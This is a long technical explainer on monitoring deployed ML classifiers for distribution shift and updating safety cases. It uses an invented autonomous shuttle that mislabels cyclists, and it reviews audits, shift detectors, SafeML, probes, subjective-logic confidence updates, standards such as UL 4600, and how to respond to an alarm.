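Labelling mistakes and incomplete sampling can both spoil an audit. If labellers mistake 1 vehicle in 200 for a cyclist, a sample of 400 from ordinary traffic will contain 2 vehicles wrongly counted as missed cyclists, twice the number of cyclists actually missed. A second person should therefore check every apparent error, which takes little time because there are few. Stored encounters omit everything the detector missed, so part of the audit should consist of randomly chosen minutes of raw video.

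### Logs that record only right or wrong

An audit is much less useful if it doesn't record the type of each error. In 1,000 random encounters, the invented classifier makes about 45 errors in the bike-rack case and 49 in the cargo-bike case. A log that recorded only whether each label was correct would make the two cases look alike, although the risk is 0.069 in the first and 0.251 in the second.

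Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. Of all the starting distributions consistent with those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system. In their example, a safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Before the monitor enters service, the assessor is 90% confident that its total failure probability meets a strict target. The assessor must reach 95% confidence that this probability is no higher than a chosen bound.

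While there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. The required number of correct runs is the same with or without failure types. After one failure, the results diverge:

- If the log does not give the type of failure, a finite number of further correct runs restores 95% confidence.
- If the log gives the type, and the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way, confidence drops to zero. No number of correct runs restores it.
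- If the log gives the type, and earlier evidence sets a minimum probability for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one case with about 9 × 10¹¹ correct runs before the failure, it takes about 10¹³ more, a thousand times as many as the log without types suggests.

Knowing the type can reduce confidence so much because one miss is strong evidence against a monitor that should hardly ever miss. A log without types does not show that evidence, and worst-case reasoning cannot make up for the gap because it covers only the evidence that the assessor puts into the model.

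When the failure types are lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination and using the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. The enormous numbers of runs come from illustrative targets and deliberately extreme starting beliefs, so an engineer should not apply the factor of a thousand elsewhere. Recording the failure types takes little effort in any case. The hypothetical shuttle's audit log needs to include the true class, the predicted class, the conditions and the software version for each encounter.

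The same paper gives another reason to be careful with long quiet periods. When the assessor has some doubt that runs are independent, worst-case confidence rises at first as correct runs accumulate, but then falls towards zero. A poor classifier can produce a very long series of correct results if conditions stay easy.

### Tracking the risk with labels

If labels arrive steadily, the operator can test continuously. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method compares bounds on the risk in service and the original risk. It makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it would raise an alarm for the cargo bikes but not for the bike racks. By a rough calculation, once the cargo bikes appeared, the hypothetical operator would need about 500 randomly chosen, labelled encounters to show that the risk exceeded 0.080. Collecting them would take ten days at 50 a day.

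The choice of bound matters when rare errors carry most of the harm. These methods need losses between 0 and 1, so the invented harm weights have to be divided by 10. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* gives Hoeffding's inequality as one way to set the margin on the original risk:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labelled examples and δ is the permitted probability of error. With 20,000 examples and δ of 0.025, the margin is 0.0096, or 0.096 in harm weights, which is larger than the shuttle's whole risk limit. The inequality allows for the largest possible variation in losses, but most encounters cause no harm. A bound that uses the observed variation would have a margin of about 0.010 in harm weights.

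The paper's own method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, reduces the number of human labels. A second model labels a large set of encounters, and people label a small set. The basic estimate is:

risk = average loss using the model's labels on the large set + average difference between the losses using human and model labels on the small set

Suppose a slow, accurate network labels a week of the invented shuttle's encounters overnight and gives an average harm of 0.050. On 1,000 other encounters, the average harm is 0.070 by human labels and 0.052 by the network's. Adding the difference of 0.018 to the network's weekly average gives a corrected estimate of 0.068. This estimate is unbiased even if the network is poor, but a poor network makes it less precise. The method also adjusts the weight given to the network's labels as data arrive.

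The guarantee on false alarms does not depend on the quality of the second model, but every period needs some human labels. The shuttle's own labels would be useless in place of the second model's, because comparing them with themselves would always give a loss of zero. Only the human labels would then provide information about the shuttle's errors.

A running average is slow to reveal a late change, so *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a change detector to the same problem. The detector's expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows, so it would tend to detect the cargo bikes sooner than a true doubling of cyclists, which raises the risk much less.

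### Detecting harmful shifts without labels

Some systems get no labels for months. For these systems, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true error with a prediction of it.

1. A second model learns from labelled data to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input.
2. On other labelled data, the engineer chooses a cut-off for the predicted error. It should pick out as many of the truly high-error inputs as possible, while no more than a set fraction of its picks, such as 20%, are wrong.
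3. In service, the monitor counts the inputs above the cut-off, subtracts an allowance for wrong picks, and raises an alarm when the rate is clearly higher than on the labelled data.

The second model only has to rank inputs roughly by error. In one set of tests, such models explained less than 30% of the variation in error, yet the cut-offs still found 40% to 90% of the high-error inputs.

| Test by Amoukou and colleagues | Harmful shifts detected, cut-off method | False alarms among its alarms | Harmful shifts detected, average of predicted errors | False alarms among its alarms |
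|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts in four tabular datasets | 83% | 11% | 67% | 41% |
| US census data from other states and years | 48% | 2% | 1% | 19% |

The census result is more relevant because the shifts were natural. The cut-off method gave few false alarms but missed about half of the harmful shifts.

The guarantee on false alarms holds only if wrong picks do not become more common in service. Amoukou and colleagues found that their data violated this assumption only slightly, but an engineer without labels cannot check it. The monitor is also not guaranteed to detect a harmful shift. If the hypothetical shuttle's second model was trained on images without cargo bikes, it might well predict a small error for a large box on wheels that the classifier labels a vehicle.

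*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews newer detectors. One by Prinster and colleagues adapts to mild changes in the inputs and is meant to diagnose whether a harmful change comes from extreme inputs or from a new relation between inputs and labels. The paper's main criticism is that none of these detectors connects an alarm to a procedure for responding.

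### SafeML and other measures of distance

Other monitors compare the inputs in service with those in training. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues store the statistical distribution of each class's features during training. In service, the system collects a buffer of inputs, measures how far each class's distribution has moved, and converts that distance into an estimate of accuracy. Inputs in service have no labels, so the classes must be the predicted ones. The system continues if the estimate is high, and asks a person to take over or uses another method if it is low.

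One of the distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Aslansefat and colleagues tested several distances on small artificial datasets and simulated network attacks, and judged this one the most effective overall. The estimates were close for accurate classifiers but could be far too high for a poor classifier, as in this artificial dataset with two classes.

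| Classifier | Lowest true accuracy in ten trials | Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate | Anderson–Darling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.996 | 0.930 | 0.993 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.508 | 0.772 | 0.903 |

The linear classifier was hardly better than guessing in its worst trial, but its accuracy as estimated from the second distance was 90%. An estimate that is reliable only for good classifiers is of little use as a safety check, although Aslansefat and colleagues stress that the work was at an early stage.

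Distance monitors also respond to harmless changes. In the invented riverside example, a larger share of the "cyclist" labels is correct than in town, so the images with that label look different on average, although the classifier's error rates are the same. The monitors can also miss a small group of new objects. In the cargo-bike case, cargo bikes make up about 2.3% of the "vehicle" labels, so they can open a gap of at most about 0.023 between the curves. With 100 labels, chance alone often produces gaps above 0.1. Even with a feature that separated cargo bikes from vehicles perfectly, the monitor would need about 3,500 "vehicle" labels to detect the change.

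*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports much faster detection, but of a much larger change. A monitor used the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the recent scores of four safety classifiers with reference scores. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, after about 40 inputs on average. The reference data were benign and the shifted data were mostly harmful prompts, so Leong points out that the test measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. A comparable change for the invented shuttle would be a move from the town to a road with only cyclists.

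*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) builds SafeML into a wider risk model. In its simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles, a classifier reads speed limit signs, and SafeML compares each image with the training data in the red, green and blue channels. A Bayesian network combines the result with evidence such as speed, distance and sensor quality. An unreliable sign reading can put the vehicle into a more cautious mode even if its speed and distance look safe.

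The paper's description of the flag is inconsistent. Its formula marks an image as unreliable if any one channel has a p-value of 0.01 or less, while one sentence in the text requires all three channels to deviate. If the channels were independent, the formula would flag about 3% of normal images, and the rule in the text would flag about one in a million. Anyone who builds such a monitor should test either rule on normal images before trusting it.

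### Monitors that learn to recognise trouble

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, train a monitor on deliberately degraded images. They took 4,110 pictures of speed limit signs, which a classifier read with 98% accuracy, and added five levels of blur and five of haze in every combination. This gave 25 datasets and 102,750 images. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each dataset and gave all its images one of three labels:

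| Classifier's accuracy on the dataset | Intended response | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | Normal operation | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Lower top speed | 7 |
| Under 40% | Stop, or hand over to a person | 3 |

A second network learned to predict this label from a single image and was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing "normal operation". The 92% may be somewhat too high, because versions of the same photograph could end up in both the training and test sets.

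The design is useful for a safety case because each output corresponds to a response that engineers have already analysed. But the monitor recognises only the kinds of degradation that someone has simulated. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real conditions are more complex and would need more factors. On the hypothetical shuttle, such a monitor could detect a dirty lens but would not flag a sharp picture of a cargo bike.

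Sandoval and Topcu use a small additional model, called a probe, to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's answers is wrong. The probe's input is the classifier's internal state, the numbers inside the network from which it calculates its answer. "Safe" and "unsafe" answers have separate probes, because a wrong "safe" answer misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" answer blocks something harmless. Separate probes gave more correct final decisions than a shared one in all 60 comparisons. The monitor then runs a cumulative sum chart on the number of doubtful answers of each kind. On the shuttle, this would mean one probe for each label, with the closest attention to "vehicle" labels that might be cyclists.

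To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added harmful and harmless items from ten categories that the probes had not seen in training. The classifier missed between 10% and 41% of the items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, and in the median run the new category made up 11.5% of traffic when the alarm was raised. This is good evidence that a probe can detect unfamiliar kinds of error, at least in text. But the cargo bikes make up only 2% of the invented shuttle's encounters. The test also did not include an attacker who adapts to the monitor, as a real one might. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the monitor can still miss a change in correctness that leaves the number of doubtful answers the same.

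### An independent sensor or observer

A second sensor can detect errors that leave no trace in the camera's output, even if it is a worse classifier than the camera. Suppose a radar on the invented shuttle recognises 70% of cyclists, labels 1% of everything else "cyclist", and makes errors independently of the camera. In ordinary traffic, there are about 1.9 encounters an hour that the camera labels "vehicle" and the radar labels "cyclist", mostly because of radar errors. In the cargo-bike case there are 4.3 an hour, a difference that would be clear within a day.

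The check depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. If the radar also mistakes every cargo bike for a vehicle, the count stays at about 1.8 an hour. Leong found this weakness in a monitor based on disagreement between two models. It detected only 1 of 50 cases in which both models already judged the content harmful. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to make the same mistakes, so a different kind of sensor is usually a better choice than a second network on the same camera.

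The cheapest independent check is to have a person ride the hypothetical shuttle and count cyclists. In five hours, they would count about 20 on average in ordinary traffic and 40 in the cargo-bike case. An alarm set at 29 or more cyclists would be false about 3% of the time in ordinary traffic and would detect the doubling about 97% of the time. The observer would probably also notice the large boxes on the cargo bikes.

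## Revising the safety argument and responding to an alarm

Suppose a cycle lane opens on the hypothetical shuttle's route and the share of cyclists doubles to 4%. After about six and a half hours of service, the cumulative sum chart raises an alarm. The safety engineer must then work out which parts of the safety case still hold and what the shuttle may do in the meantime. Both tasks are much easier if the engineers linked the encounter rate to the safety case before the shuttle entered service.

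### From an assumption to a claim with an indicator

A safety performance indicator, a term from UL 4600, is a measured quantity with a threshold. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that each indicator is attached to a specific claim in the safety case, and that crossing the threshold counts as a violation of that claim. Lagging indicators, such as accidents, record harm or failures that have already happened. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give earlier warning. An encounter share is a leading indicator, because it can cross its threshold before anyone gets hurt.

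The engineers therefore turn the assumed share into a claim that evidence can support or refute. In the table, the invented operator has now tested the classifier on 10,000 pedestrians, so the cautious figure for the tolerable share of cyclists is 2.6%.

| Claim (invented) | Indicator | Threshold | Claims that fail with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists make up 1.5% to 2.5% of encounters | Corrected share over four weeks | 95% interval entirely outside the range | The classifier mistakes a cyclist for a vehicle 0.4 times an hour |
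| The risk is at most 0.080 per encounter | 95% upper bound on the risk | 0.080 | The shuttle is acceptably safe on this route |
| The confusion matrix is still accurate | Cyclists among 400 audited "vehicle" labels | 4 | Both claims above |

Engineers have to base the safety threshold on the tolerable rate. If they set it at the assumed share of 2%, the observed share would exceed it in about half of all ordinary months, and people would soon ignore the alarm.

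Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, find the indicators a safety case needs by going through its argument one element at a time. For each element, they write down what could prove it false in service, then specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value triggers action. In their example of a self-driving car, one trigger is a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing. The car did comfortably better in testing than its safety requirement, so this trigger leaves time to investigate before the car breaches the requirement.

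Another of their challenges is that the operating context differs from the one predicted during development, which would undermine the claim that the test cases were sufficient. This challenge is triggered when camera images fall outside the test distribution, judged by properties such as light levels, surfaces and colours. Twice as many cyclists in good light would probably not trigger it, so class shares need a separate trigger.

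### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 provides the mechanism of claims and indicators. The operation-phase clause of ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to have a process for observing vehicles in the field and for evaluating and resolving any new risk. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also covers measures during operation and calls for the assurance argument to stay valid over the life of the system.

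IEC 61511-1, a process industry standard, comes closest to encounter-rate monitoring. According to Jaradat and Punnekkat's *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, it requires operators to check whether the reliability figures assumed during design match those seen in operation. None of these standards gives a maximum share of cyclists, so the operator has to derive and defend that limit.

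### Tracing a breach through the argument

Jaradat and Punnekkat record each monitored assumption in a safety contract. The contract contains the assumed failure rate of a component, the highest rate at which the system still meets its target, and references to the parts of the safety analysis and the argument that depend on the assumption. If the observed rate exceeds the maximum, the contract is broken, and engineers can use the references to find where to start revising.

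Their example is a factory vehicle that must not lose its ability to detect obstacles. They vary one failure rate at a time until the whole system just reaches its limit, much as the shuttle's engineers derived the tolerable share. The control system could fail about 8.5 times as often as assumed. Each of the two laser sensors could fail about 8,000 times as often, because the other sensor would take over. (The example compares a probability of failure over a year with a limit per hour, so the true margins are even larger.)

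The contract allows the control system at most one failure in about 33 million years of operation. No fleet could confirm such a rate, and a single failure would break the contract. Encounter rates suit contracts much better, since the hypothetical shuttle meets several cyclists an hour. Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate 70% and 90% confidence limits on each observed rate, but they judge whether a contract is broken by comparing the observed rate itself with the maximum. A contract for the cyclist share should use the confidence limit.

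A broken assumption does not always mean danger. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues discuss an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed. Engineers proved mathematically that the vehicle would avoid obstacles, but the proof assumed, among other things, that it never misses an obstacle and that it measures its distance to obstacles accurately. The assumption about distances matters only after the vehicle has detected an obstacle, and the assumption about missed obstacles matters only before then.

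Ruchkin and colleagues combine the assumptions in a logical formula that includes only those relevant at the moment. The printed formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, but the text explains them correctly. They then plan to estimate the probability that the relevant assumptions hold. This is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the vehicle may be safe even when the proof no longer applies. Their position paper reports no results from such a monitor.

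The same is true of the shuttle's argument. A cyclist share of 4% always makes the claim about 0.4 mistakes an hour false, but it may not make the claim about total risk false, because total risk also depends on the other shares. If most pedestrians had left the route, for example, the risk would still meet its limit.

### Recalculating with an upper bound

The most direct way to update the argument is to recalculate the risk sum with the new shares. With 4% cyclists, 18% pedestrians and 78% vehicles, the invented shuttle's risk is 0.091 per encounter. After four weeks, the 95% upper bound, which allows for sampling error in both the shares and the test results, is about 0.099. Both figures exceed 0.080, so the claim about total risk fails.

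The engineers should estimate the new class shares from encounters after the alarm. A chart raises its alarm when counts are high, so the encounters that triggered it tend to overstate the change.

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, automate a similar calculation. They divide inputs into familiar and shifted, and use a detector to flag images that look shifted. They correct the count of flags with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, then multiply the probability of each outcome by its cost.

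In their medical example, a network outlines polyps, which are small growths in the bowel. A correct result costs $635, and a miss costs $6,735 in total. Having a clinician review every case would cost about $1,925 per patient, which they use as the maximum tolerable risk. The network used alone exceeds this limit when about 40% of the data are shifted. If a clinician reviews the cases the detector flags, the limit is reached at about 90%. The costs are illustrative, but the example shows how a fallback can raise the tolerable rate of shifted data without changing the classifier.

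For the network used alone, the estimated risk was much too low when most data were shifted, probably because "shifted" covers very different images. The network was right on 87% of familiar test images, 71% and 74% of images in two other collections, and only 33% in a third. Someone who measured its accuracy on one of the easier collections would underestimate the risk on the hardest, even if the detector counted shifted images accurately.

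A reviewer can check every step of the recalculation, and every number in it has a practical meaning. But the result depends entirely on the confusion matrix, so the audit has its own indicator.

### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

CUBICS, the method developed by Herd and colleagues, keeps a separate performance estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. It then weights these estimates by how often each situation occurs. The estimates are opinions in subjective logic, a way of reasoning with probabilities that keeps uncertainty as a separate number. After r successes and s failures, an opinion consists of:

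belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three add up to 1. The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half.

Sometimes the system cannot be sure which situation it is in. CUBICS then divides each result among the situations in proportion to their probabilities:

- after a success, r for each situation rises by the probability of that situation
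- after a failure, s for each situation rises by the probability of that situation

If the invented shuttle assigns probability 0.8 to dry weather and 0.2 to wet, one missed cyclist adds 0.8 failures to the dry record and 0.2 to the wet record. This rule ignores the evidence that the miss provides about the weather. The classifier mislabels 15% of cyclists in the dry and 40% in the wet, so by Bayes' rule a miss raises the probability of wet weather from 0.2 to 0.4. Because the update adds only 0.2 failures to the wet record, it makes the estimated error rates for the two conditions closer than the true rates.

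Herd and colleagues simulated eight situations with failure rates they had set, and the estimates converged on those rates within 5,000 cycles. The situation was always known, so the simulation did not test how results are divided among situations.

They then applied the method to the people in their driving images. Pooling all the results gave an expected recall, the fraction of people found, of 0.653. Weighting the situations gave the same figure, but with 21 times the uncertainty. For bicycles, cars and trucks, weighting gave between 15 and 25 times the uncertainty.

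The two recall figures had to agree, because the weights came from the same images as the results. The larger uncertainty makes the 95% interval about 4.6 times as wide, roughly plus or minus 2.8 percentage points instead of the 0.6 that pooling gives. Part of this increase probably comes from the number of situations. Averaging the situations' uncertainties by frequency multiplies the pooled value by roughly the number of situations, so dividing the same data more finely makes the result look less certain. An engineer should not treat the factor of 21 as a measured property of the detector.

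The sensitivity tests varied three things:

- The starting assumption hardly affected clear days, for which there were 4,242 results. For fog at dawn or dusk, with 22 results, moving from a pessimistic to an optimistic start raised the expected recall from 0.217 to 0.283.
- Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned up to half of the clear-day results to a harder situation. Snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately, but even a small number of misplaced results visibly improved the estimate for fog.
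- Only one truck appeared on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gave an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, a more sensible answer than a recall of zero.

The method is most useful when the mix of situations changes. If the share of the invented shuttle's encounters with cyclists that happen in wet weather rises from a fifth to two-fifths, the engineers can calculate without new tests that the expected error rate for cyclists rises from 20% to 25%. Herd and colleagues did not test such a change. They also acknowledge that CUBICS never gives less weight to old results, counts every missed person as equally serious, and leaves out situations that nobody has listed.

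### Penalising violations at once

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use subjective logic for a different purpose. They want confidence in a claim to grow slowly while an indicator stays within its threshold and to fall immediately when it does not. Their update has two steps:

1. Add the indicator's latest successes and failures to the evidence for the claim.
2. Move some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator.

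They tested it in simulation on a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. They converted this into an opinion and added uncertainty because the test data might not have been good enough. In the simulation, a frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The indicator updates the claim every ten frames.

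When the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones blocked others from view, belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. A short drive at night supplied little evidence, so considerable uncertainty remained.

The difference from an ordinary Bayesian update is large. Suppose 3 frames out of 10 violate the indicator. An ordinary Bayesian update adds 7 successes and 3 failures to the original test results, which lowers the expected recall by only about 0.1 percentage points. In subjective logic, the disbelief in the indicator is 3/12, or 0.25. If the second step moves that fraction of the belief, belief in the claim falls from 0.96 to about 0.72.

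Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately, and it makes sense for an operator who has to react within minutes, because a long record of good results cannot hide a sudden failure. But the result no longer measures how likely the claim is to be true. Even a detector that performs exactly as claimed will have some bad frames by chance, and each one brings a penalty. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, although neighbouring frames usually show the same cones. And it needs the true number of cones, which is available in the simulator but not on a road.

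For the invented shuttle, the engineers should recalculate with an upper bound to decide whether the risk claim holds. CUBICS is worth adding if they have enough results for each condition. The control room could use a penalty rule to decide when to slow the shuttle, but the engineers should not use that rule to get a probability for the safety case.

### Confirming the alarm and limiting exposure

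The response to an alarm starts with a labelled audit. Suppose the shuttle's engineers check 100 "cyclist" labels and 400 "vehicle" labels from after the alarm, and find that 70 of the "cyclist" labels are correct and 2 of the "vehicle" labels are really cyclists. If the classifier had been mistaking bicycles on car racks for cyclists, only about 35 of the "cyclist" labels would have been correct. If it had been mistaking cargo bikes for vehicles, about 10 of the "vehicle" labels would have been cyclists. The engineers conclude that there really are more cyclists.

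Collecting those labels takes time, and the estimated risk is already over the limit, so the operator slows the shuttle from 15 to 10 km/h without waiting for the audit. If the alarm turns out to be false, the slowdown will only have made passengers' trips longer.

Suppose simulations show that the lower speed halves all the harm weights. The risk then falls from 0.091 to 0.045 per encounter, but the number of mistakes stays the same. With 8 cyclists an hour, the shuttle still mistakes a cyclist for a vehicle 0.8 times an hour, which is above the operator's separate limit of 0.7.

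Slowing the shuttle from 15 to 10 km/h does not change how many cyclists it meets per hour if equal numbers ride in each direction at 15 km/h. It meets fewer head-on, but others now overtake it. One encounter in six is then with a cyclist coming from behind, whom the classifier may recognise less well. The rates at which the shuttle meets vehicles and pedestrians also change with its speed, so the engineers should not compare counts at 10 km/h with recordings made at 15 km/h.

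The operator can also reduce the domain, for example by suspending the service in rush hours. In the invented town, cyclists now make up 8% of encounters in the two rush hours and 3% in the other eight hours. Without the rush hours, the share would be 3%, which is still above the cautious limit of 2.6% at normal speed. But the shuttle would meet 6 cyclists an hour and make 0.6 serious mistakes, within the limit of 0.7. With both measures in place, the risk is about 0.039 per encounter, and the shuttle meets both limits.

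Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend updating the safety case for such an interim period, stating the restrictions at the top level and continuing to monitor. In an extreme case, the operator would have to ground the fleet. For example, if the shuttle's audit had found the cargo bikes, even halving the harm weights would have left the risk at 0.126.

They also ask for an impact assessment that looks beyond the indicator. A breach may affect one region or the whole fleet, it may reveal a fault in another component, or the trigger may have been wrong from the start. If the engineers can show that the system is still safe, perhaps because another sensor compensates, they should record that rebuttal in the argument so that a later reviewer can see why the operator took no further action.

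### Adjusting the classifier to the new shares

The operator would like to return to the normal timetable, and one option is to change how the classifier chooses its labels. If its probabilities are well calibrated, the engineers can adjust them to the new mix in the same way as EM does in each round:

adjusted probability = original probability × new share / training share

After rescaling, some of the invented shuttle's encounters that were narrowly "vehicle" become "cyclist".

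Sipka and colleagues compared this adjustment with retraining on data sampled to match the new class shares. Some of their image datasets had equal class shares and others had very uneven ones.

| Image collection and change of mix | Accuracy without adjustment | Adjusted to the known new shares | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, even to uneven | 63.8% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Places365, uneven to even | 25.1% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
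| ImageNet, uneven to even | 34.3% | 37.3% | 30.0% |

Adjustment was better in every case and takes almost no computing time, although each case included only one retraining run. But the new class shares have to be accurate. When Sipka and colleagues estimated them by plain inversion of the confusion matrix, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 19.0%, far below the unadjusted classifier's. Their own method, which rules out negative shares, gave 35.9% when it used the classifier's probabilities. They advise against estimating the shares at all when there are extremely few new examples.

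Medical studies support the same conclusion. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* covers 30 classification tasks and measures results by expected cost, which, like the shuttle's risk sum, combines class shares, error rates and the cost of each error. Decision rules tuned on development data failed when prevalence changed. The journal paper that followed, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), argues that research on new training methods and network designs often overlooks this problem.

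Ordinary calibration does not correct for a change in how often each class occurs. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 73.9% of the development cases were benign, compared with 52.2% of the test cases. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more reliable on the development data but could not correct for the different class shares in the test data. A separate correction for those shares reduced the calibration error on the test cases, both overall and for malignant cases.

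A new decision rule changes the classifier's confusion matrix, which can mislead a monitor. Suppose the adjusted shuttle classifier recognises 88% of cyclists in a held-out test and labels 5% of them "vehicle" and 7% "pedestrian". It also labels 2.5% of vehicles and 5% of pedestrians "cyclist", up from 1% and 3%. On a route with 4% cyclists, the share of "cyclist" labels rises from 4.5% to 6.4% on the day of the update. A monitor that still used the old matrix would report 6.4% cyclists, although the true share was still 4%.

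Before releasing the new rule, the engineers therefore have to run it on the whole test set and recalculate the confusion matrix, the tolerable share and the chart's baseline. They can do this without new driving if they stored the classifier's probabilities. They can also keep the old rule running in the background just for counting, so that counts from before and after the update remain comparable. Adjusting the rule automatically every month would be a bad idea, because the matrix would change each time and nobody would have tested the latest version.

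A rule that minimises expected harm can change the labels even more. With the invented harm weights, it would label an object "cyclist" rather than "vehicle" whenever the chance of a cyclist was more than about 1%, so the shuttle would brake for many ordinary cars.

### Revising the record without hiding the problem

The quickest way to stop the alarm is to change the assumed share in the record from 2% to 4%, but the risk at normal speed would still be 0.091. Small changes to other figures can also hide the problem. For example, lowering the harm weight of the worst errors from 10 to 8 would make no one safer, but it would reduce the calculated risk at 4% cyclists to 0.076, which is within the limit.

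Engineers can legitimately raise a class's assumed share if they first show that the risk meets its limit at the higher share, using error rates and harm weights that they did not choose in response to the alarm. Someone who is not responsible for keeping the service running should approve the change. The record should keep the old entry and the reason for replacing it, because each small increase in a series can look harmless on its own.

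The invented operator compares four ways of running the full timetable with 4% cyclists:

| Option (invented) | Risk per encounter | 95% upper bound | Cyclists mistaken for vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, normal speed | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.8 |
| Old rule, 10 km/h | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted rule, normal speed | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.4 |
| Adjusted rule, 10 km/h in rush hours only | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.4 |
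| Limit | | 0.080 | 0.7 |

The old rule makes too many serious mistakes at either speed. The adjusted rule meets both limits at normal speed, but its upper bound leaves no margin for an increase in cyclists, and a new cycle lane may well attract more of them. The safety engineer therefore proposes using the adjusted rule with the lower speed during rush hours, and an independent assessor approves the proposal after checking the new test results.

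In the revised record, the assumed share of cyclists is 4%, with a range of 3% to 5%. The cautious tolerable share is now about 5.9%, provided that the rush-hour share remains twice the average. Until the new software and the new chart baseline are both in place, the shuttle stays at 10 km/h and does not run in rush hours.
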